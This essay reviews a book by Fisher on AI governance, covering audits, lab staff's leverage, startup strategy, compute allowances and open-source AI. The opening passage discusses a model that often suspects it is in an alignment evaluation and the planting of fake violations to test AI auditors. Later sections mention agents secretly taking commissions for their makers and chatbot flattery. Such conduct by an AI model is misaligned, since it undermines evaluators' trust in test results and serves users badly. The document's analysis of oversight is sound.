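Planting violations to check an auditor works only if the auditor behaves the same way when it thinks the violations are real. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise.

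This is a bigger problem for audits that question a finished model than for the ones Fisher proposes, because training records stay the same whatever the model suspects. Continuous inspection also helps, because planted violations can be mixed in with real work. An auditor that can't tell them apart would have to be honest all the time to avoid being caught. Making the fakes convincing will get harder as models improve, so the people running the relay would need to keep finding new ones, or use real violations from the past that the model had never seen.

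### How much power do researchers have?

Labs have little reason to accept this much inspection unless somebody makes them, and Fisher thinks their researchers can. The hardest projects need the most talented people, who can choose where to work, and Fisher says this gives AI researchers incredible power over how the technology develops. Automation will end that power, including his own. In *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions*, he told founders that after AGI, the owners of capital won't need people like him to approve of what they build.

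Employees have forced major decisions by acting together. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its staff protested. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. The OpenAI staff used their leverage to overrule the body responsible for overseeing the company, so collective action by employees doesn't necessarily lead to more oversight.

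People acting alone or in small groups have less of it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

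Outsiders can't settle who is right without the investigation's evidence. The public heard both accounts, which supports Fisher, since a fully automated lab would have had nobody to dispute its version. But the company still released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the month after it dismissed three specialists. If Korbak's account is correct, the case also shows the problem that memory-free audits are meant to solve. Human evaluators remember what a lab's staff tell them, so the lab has a reason to police every conversation.

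A resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had no visible effect on the company's plans either, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic later delayed its next main training run, but Amodei said no incident had prompted this, so the delay isn't good evidence that resigning changes a company's plans. Critics who stay can speak out too, as Evan Hubinger did in September when he warned about superintelligence.

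According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, employees with serious safety concerns decide almost entirely on their own whether to raise them internally, go to a regulator or leak to the press. The initiative, founded by Karl Koch, runs a service, Third Opinion, that lets them consult independent experts anonymously. This could make the leverage Fisher describes easier to use, because employees could find out whether a concern was well founded before risking their careers over it.

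### Actions, not words

Fisher advises the public to judge AI companies only by what they do, because the stakes are too high to trust anything else. He wants people to pay particular attention to anyone who promotes AI for government without also promoting oversight. One of his examples is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit meant to benefit all humanity. He wrote in May 2025 that it was trying to become a for-profit company and abandon that mission. This was already somewhat out of date, because OpenAI had said five days before the date on the book that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. Fisher's rule applies to that promise too, since formal control matters only if the nonprofit uses it.

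The same rule can be applied to a new set of promises about audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

These commitments are a step towards what Fisher wants. They come while people still build the models, so the auditors could witness the first link in a trust relay. But Fisher wants audits to be a condition of selling AI to the government, with Congress able to check the results. Instead, the companies choose and pay their own auditors under an agreement with the president, whose power Fisher most wants to restrain. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after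 the auditors are supposed to be in place. A company can also hire an auditor without settling whether the auditor may read the training data, how often, or what happens if the company refuses.

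## What Fisher tells founders and citizens to do

Most people will never work at an AI lab, so they can't use the leverage Fisher thinks its researchers have. Most of his advice to citizens comes from *Liberty by Design*. His advice to founders comes from the talk he gave in June 2025 at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, which about 2,500 invited students attended, according to *Providence To San Francisco* (Kumar, 2026).

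Fisher gave the students more questions than answers. Earlier in his career he had done well by predicting where technology was heading, but he could no longer do so. According to *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions*, he now saw only about three weeks ahead. He told the students that confusion is the start of something interesting.

Fisher asks founders for a two-year plan, though he can see only three weeks ahead himself. They can prepare for AGI without knowing when it will come by checking whether a decision would still make sense if it arrived in two years, and also if it didn't. A ten-year lease on an office for 200 people fails the first check, and closing the company to wait for AGI fails the second. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and expects AGI around 2030, gives similar advice in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. He says anyone starting a company in deep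 tech, meaning difficult science or engineering, has to consider that AGI will appear partway through.

Fisher also wants founders to ask whether they should start a company at all. Someone who hopes to grow fast and sell may not need a business that lasts. Anyone with longer plans has to explain why customers would still pay once they can ask an AI for the same thing.

### When the customer can build the product

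In the book, Fisher expects the cost of making software to fall to zero, so that every business can have programs made for its exact needs. In the talk, he suggested that large businesses with strong AI agents could choose products much faster, or build the software they need and stop buying it from software companies. Founders had assumed that AI would spread slowly because large businesses are slow to adopt new products.

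Some teams already build their own software. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?* describes the head of a 70-person team who needed a system for managing staff records, leave and attendance. He had his HR manager talk to Claude for two hours about how the work was done. Claude turned the interview into a list of tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and 48 hours later the system worked.

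Suppose a small company sells scheduling software to 200 clinics for $30,000 a year each, earning $6 million a year. A clinic could have AI write a replacement for $5,000, but would then need part of an engineer's time to maintain it, at perhaps $50,000 a year. Over three years the clinic would spend $155,000 on its own version, compared with $90,000 for the company's. A founder looking six months ahead would therefore think the business was safe.

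Now suppose that within two years an AI agent can do the upkeep for $8,000 a year. The clinic's own version would cost $29,000 over three years. To stay cheaper, the company would have to cut its price to about $9,000 a year, and its revenue would fall to $1.8 million. It might survive, because it can fix a fault once for all 200 clinics, while a clinic with its own software has to find and fix every fault alone. But the company could no longer pay the staff of a $6 million business. A founder who saw this coming would hire fewer people now and use the time before prices fall to learn what an outsider with an AI couldn't easily find out about clinics.

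In this example, the clinic's decision depends much more on the cost of upkeep than on the cost of writing the code. Boris Cherny of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, says that automating the writing of code at Anthropic moved the bottleneck to reviewing it, and then to maintenance and security. Fortune (2026) reports that teams of Claude instances now review the code and a human still approves the result. Cherny calls these reviews expensive but thorough. Other automated routines tidy the code and scan it for weaknesses. A clinic that builds its own software takes on all of this work, though it can increasingly buy AI to do it.

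It also has to know what to build. In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system for coordinating AI agents. Within an hour it had generated what Dogan's team had built over the previous year, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Dogan called the result an imperfect toy version. The team had spent that year weighing different designs, so Dogan knew what to ask for and could judge the result. A customer without that experience might get working code for the wrong product.

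### Is this the best time to start a company?

Several speakers at the 2026 AI Startup School, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Y Combinator president Garry Tan, said there had never been a better time to start a company. According to a summary by the law firm Fredrikson, their two reasons were that AI weakens the advantage of established companies and that one founder or a small group with AI agents can do more than ever before.

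Fisher is less sure about the first reason, because established companies will have the same AI and already have customers. He suggests that in some industries, adding AI to an existing product may beat building a new one. The second reason applies equally to customers. If three founders with agents can build a product that once took fifty people, three of a customer's employees may be able to build it too.

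The speakers also have a financial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, OpenAI sells them models and Y Combinator invests in them. But Tan offers some evidence. In an undated interview with Warner, in *Garry Tan*, he says startups in Y Combinator's programme used to increase their revenue by 2 to 4 percent a week and now manage 10 to 20 percent, because customers who see a demonstration want the product immediately. Over three months, the old rate would multiply revenue by about 1.3 to 1.6, and the new one by about 3 to 9.

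If most businesses had stopped buying software and started building it, new companies would struggle to sell so much so quickly. Forrester's article also disputes the common view that cheap code will lead businesses to build their own tools and disrupt subscription software. The HR system, by contrast, is a single, newly built example from one small team. The evidence so far suggests that Fisher was right about customers buying faster, while a general move away from bought software is still only a possibility. Quick sales don't settle the longer-term question, though, because customers who can adopt a product in a week may be able to drop it just as fast.

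### Whose side is the agent on?

Fisher said that in 2025 an AI agent worked for about five minutes before its user had to check the result. He expected later agents to work for days or weeks. Few businesses would let an agent change their databases for a week unless they trusted it, so Fisher thinks the market will push companies to make progress on alignment.

The market will probably reward reliability that customers can see, but it is less likely to punish hidden bias. Suppose an agent books a hotel that costs $10 more than an equally good one because the hotel pays the agent's maker a commission. The traveller gets a decent room and never finds out. Fisher worries about agents that secretly serve the company behind them, and about who controls what an agent knows when people have one agent for work and another for private life. The AI audits he proposes could look for hidden commissions,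 but someone would first have to decide which commissions an agent may accept.

A company can also serve its users badly by giving them what they seem to want. People often enjoy flattery from a chatbot and may use the chatbot more because of it. But Fisher expects that almost everyone, if asked to choose a principle for the AI to follow, would choose one that ruled out flattery. A founder who measures only how long people use a product will therefore reach a different conclusion about how it should behave than if they had asked its users.

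Fisher also asks whether AI should be neutral infrastructure, like the electricity grid. A power company doesn't give worse service to factories that compete with its other businesses. AI labs sell models to startups while also selling products that compete with them, so a lab could keep its best model for itself or charge rivals more. A rule requiring labs to treat customers equally would help founders. But a grid supplies a tyrant like any other customer, and Fisher wants government AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, so the rule couldn't require labs to allow every use.

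### What would still be hard to copy

Startups used to protect themselves by collecting data that nobody else had. Fisher thinks this works less well now that general models have learned so much from public sources. Clever engineering, such as sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one, might give a company an advantage for a year or two. For a longer-lasting advantage, he points to chips, energy, manufacturing, infrastructure and advanced robotics, and to know-how that companies have kept off the internet. TSMC and ASML, in the chip industry, have a great deal of this know-how.

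Secrecy alone may not protect such knowledge for long. AI can pick up unwritten skills through practice, as Fisher argues in the book, and robots can do much of their practising in simulation. But in a chip factory, it may take months to find out whether a process change worked, and each attempt uses costly equipment. A company's know-how should stay protected longest where practice is slow and expensive and simulations are poor.

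Students would also find those businesses the hardest to start. A new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, so on Fisher's timetable, AGI might arrive before the factory opened. A more realistic plan would be to learn from an existing manufacturer by working closely with it on a narrow problem.

Fisher ended by asking the students to think beyond their startups' survival and consider what society needs, as well as following Y Combinator's advice to make something people want. He thinks people in Silicon Valley talk less about changing the world than they once did and more about making money, even though they now better understand how much AI could change society. He warned the students that this might be the last company they ever built, and so one of their last chances to have an influence. According to Summify's summary of Y Combinator's recording, he also argued that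 products that are good for society can attract demand and succeed. That is true of some products, such as a tool that finds errors in hospital bills, but others, such as an independent check on government AI, may have no paying customer until a law creates one.

### What Fisher asks citizens to do now

Fisher wants everyone to join the debate about AI, because otherwise a few people will make the most important decisions. He asks readers to learn how AI works, discuss it, write about it, and press for good policies at work and in politics. The web edition of the book also encourages people to help with alignment research and AI policy, the two subjects it leaves to others.

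Fisher compares the debate about AI to the public debate about nuclear weapons. People can have sensible opinions about who should control a bomb or an AI system without being able to build one. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But the American public learned about the bomb only after its government had built it and used it on Hiroshima. Fisher's approach depends on the debate happening before AGI is built, while citizens still have leverage. They have one advantage over the public of 1945, since they can use AI themselves and see what it does.

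Fisher's hardest request is that people distrust leaders they like. He wants safeguards strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant, and thinks that adopting every AI policy of either the left or the right would probably lead to disaster. A president can usually ignore criticism from the other party, but supporters are harder to ignore because the president's allies in Congress need their votes. If supporters demanded oversight, a friendly subcommittee might act on a warning it would otherwise ignore. Few people do this, because they would also have to accept limits on policies they want.

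### Why compute as well as income?

Fisher expects automation to force society to rethink what jobs are for. A job gives people an income, but it also gives them some power, because an employer needs their cooperation. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would replace the wages but not that power. Whoever controlled the payments could also threaten to stop them.

In the talk, Fisher asked whether people might need universal basic compute as well as, or instead of, a basic income. In the book he proposes a computational birthright, a guaranteed allowance of compute that citizens can't transfer. Sam Altman has suggested something similar, but in Summify's *Universal Basic Compute* each person could use or resell their share of a future model. Resale would help someone who needed rent money more than AI, but it would also let rich buyers buy up the compute the policy had distributed,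 much as they could buy up votes if people could sell them.

A ban on transfers is hard to reconcile with Fisher's story about the president in 2030, in which a million citizens uncover North Korea's deception by pooling their compute. The law would have to let people lend their allowance to a common project while preventing an employer or a political party from pressuring them to do so. A system for pooling compute could reduce that pressure by hiding who had contributed, much as secret ballots protect voters.

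The allowance would compete with the compute that Fisher wants for defence. Giving each of 340 million Americans a GPU, as in his comparison of free countries and dictatorships, would cost about $10 trillion at $30,000 each. Running them would take 340 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the country's generating capacity. A more plausible allowance is a hundredth of a GPU each, or about 15 minutes a day on one chip. That would take 3.4 million GPUs, costing about $100 billion, or an eighth of a year's military budget, before buildings and electricity. If a million people pooled their shares, they would have 10,000 GPUs, enough for serious research but far fewer than a leading lab has.

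A general facing a cyberattack would still want those 3.4 million chips. In Fisher's story, citizens can step in only because they still have their compute after Congress has given up its own. Letting the government take the allowance in an emergency would remove this last check when it was most needed, but protecting all of it might weaken the country's defence. The best compromise would be to protect a small part absolutely and let the government borrow the rest for a few weeks at a time. The protected part would also have to be in data centres that the president couldn't simply switch off.

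### Open-source AI

Citizens with compute also need a model to run on it. If they depended on one company's AI, the company could withdraw it, or a government could pressure the company to change it. Fisher wants them to have open-source AI, whose makers publish the training data and process as well as the weights. But he wants it to be weaker than the best closed models, to give society some protection from misuse.

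By December 2026, models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best public ones, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. That leaves little time to fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Attackers can run such models privately, where no company can refuse a request or cut off access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that AI will make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging. Organisations can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, so the threat of hacking is a stronger reason to improve security than to ban open models. The case for a ban would be stronger if a model helped people make biological weapons, because vaccines can't be produced as quickly as software updates.

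Fisher's condition that open models be weaker than the frontier doesn't deal with this, because frontier models keep getting more capable. A three-month lag may be enough to keep open models harmless one year but not the next. A limit based on what a model can do would work better, although the United States couldn't impose it on a Chinese lab.

Downloadable weights also give citizens less than Fisher wants. People can run the model privately and keep it even if its maker withdraws it, but they can't inspect the training data for signs of a backdoor. So the public already faces most of the risk of fully open models without the transparency that would make them easier to trust. A government that wanted to follow Fisher's advice could pay for a fully open model of modest ability, which would add little to what attackers can already download.

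### Personal AI and citizens' assemblies

Fisher wants people to have such a model as a personal AI that checks what they hear in the news against public records. If a senator said a bill would protect rural hospitals, the AI could read all 900 pages of the bill, find the section that cut the hospitals' funding and look up how the senator had voted on it. Few voters have time to do this, and a local newspaper may no longer have a reporter to do it.

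The AI could check only what the government publishes, so it would be little help against abuses hidden in secret systems. People might also prefer an AI that told them their own side was right, the same problem with flattery that Fisher described to founders. Showing the exact passage behind each answer would partly help, because a neighbour with different politics could then check it.

Fisher also wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study a question and recommend what to do. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly's 99 members heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended allowing abortion in more circumstances than most politicians had expected. Voters then approved the constitutional change by about two to one. Members chosen by lot don't need donors or a party's support, so an assembly could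 be well suited to settling questions in which politicians have a personal interest, such as how closely Congress should watch a president.

The Irish process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting to the vote. An assembly that slow couldn't respond to an automated government in time, but it could help write the rules before one exists. It could decide, for example, how much of the computational birthright a president may borrow in an emergency, and for how long.
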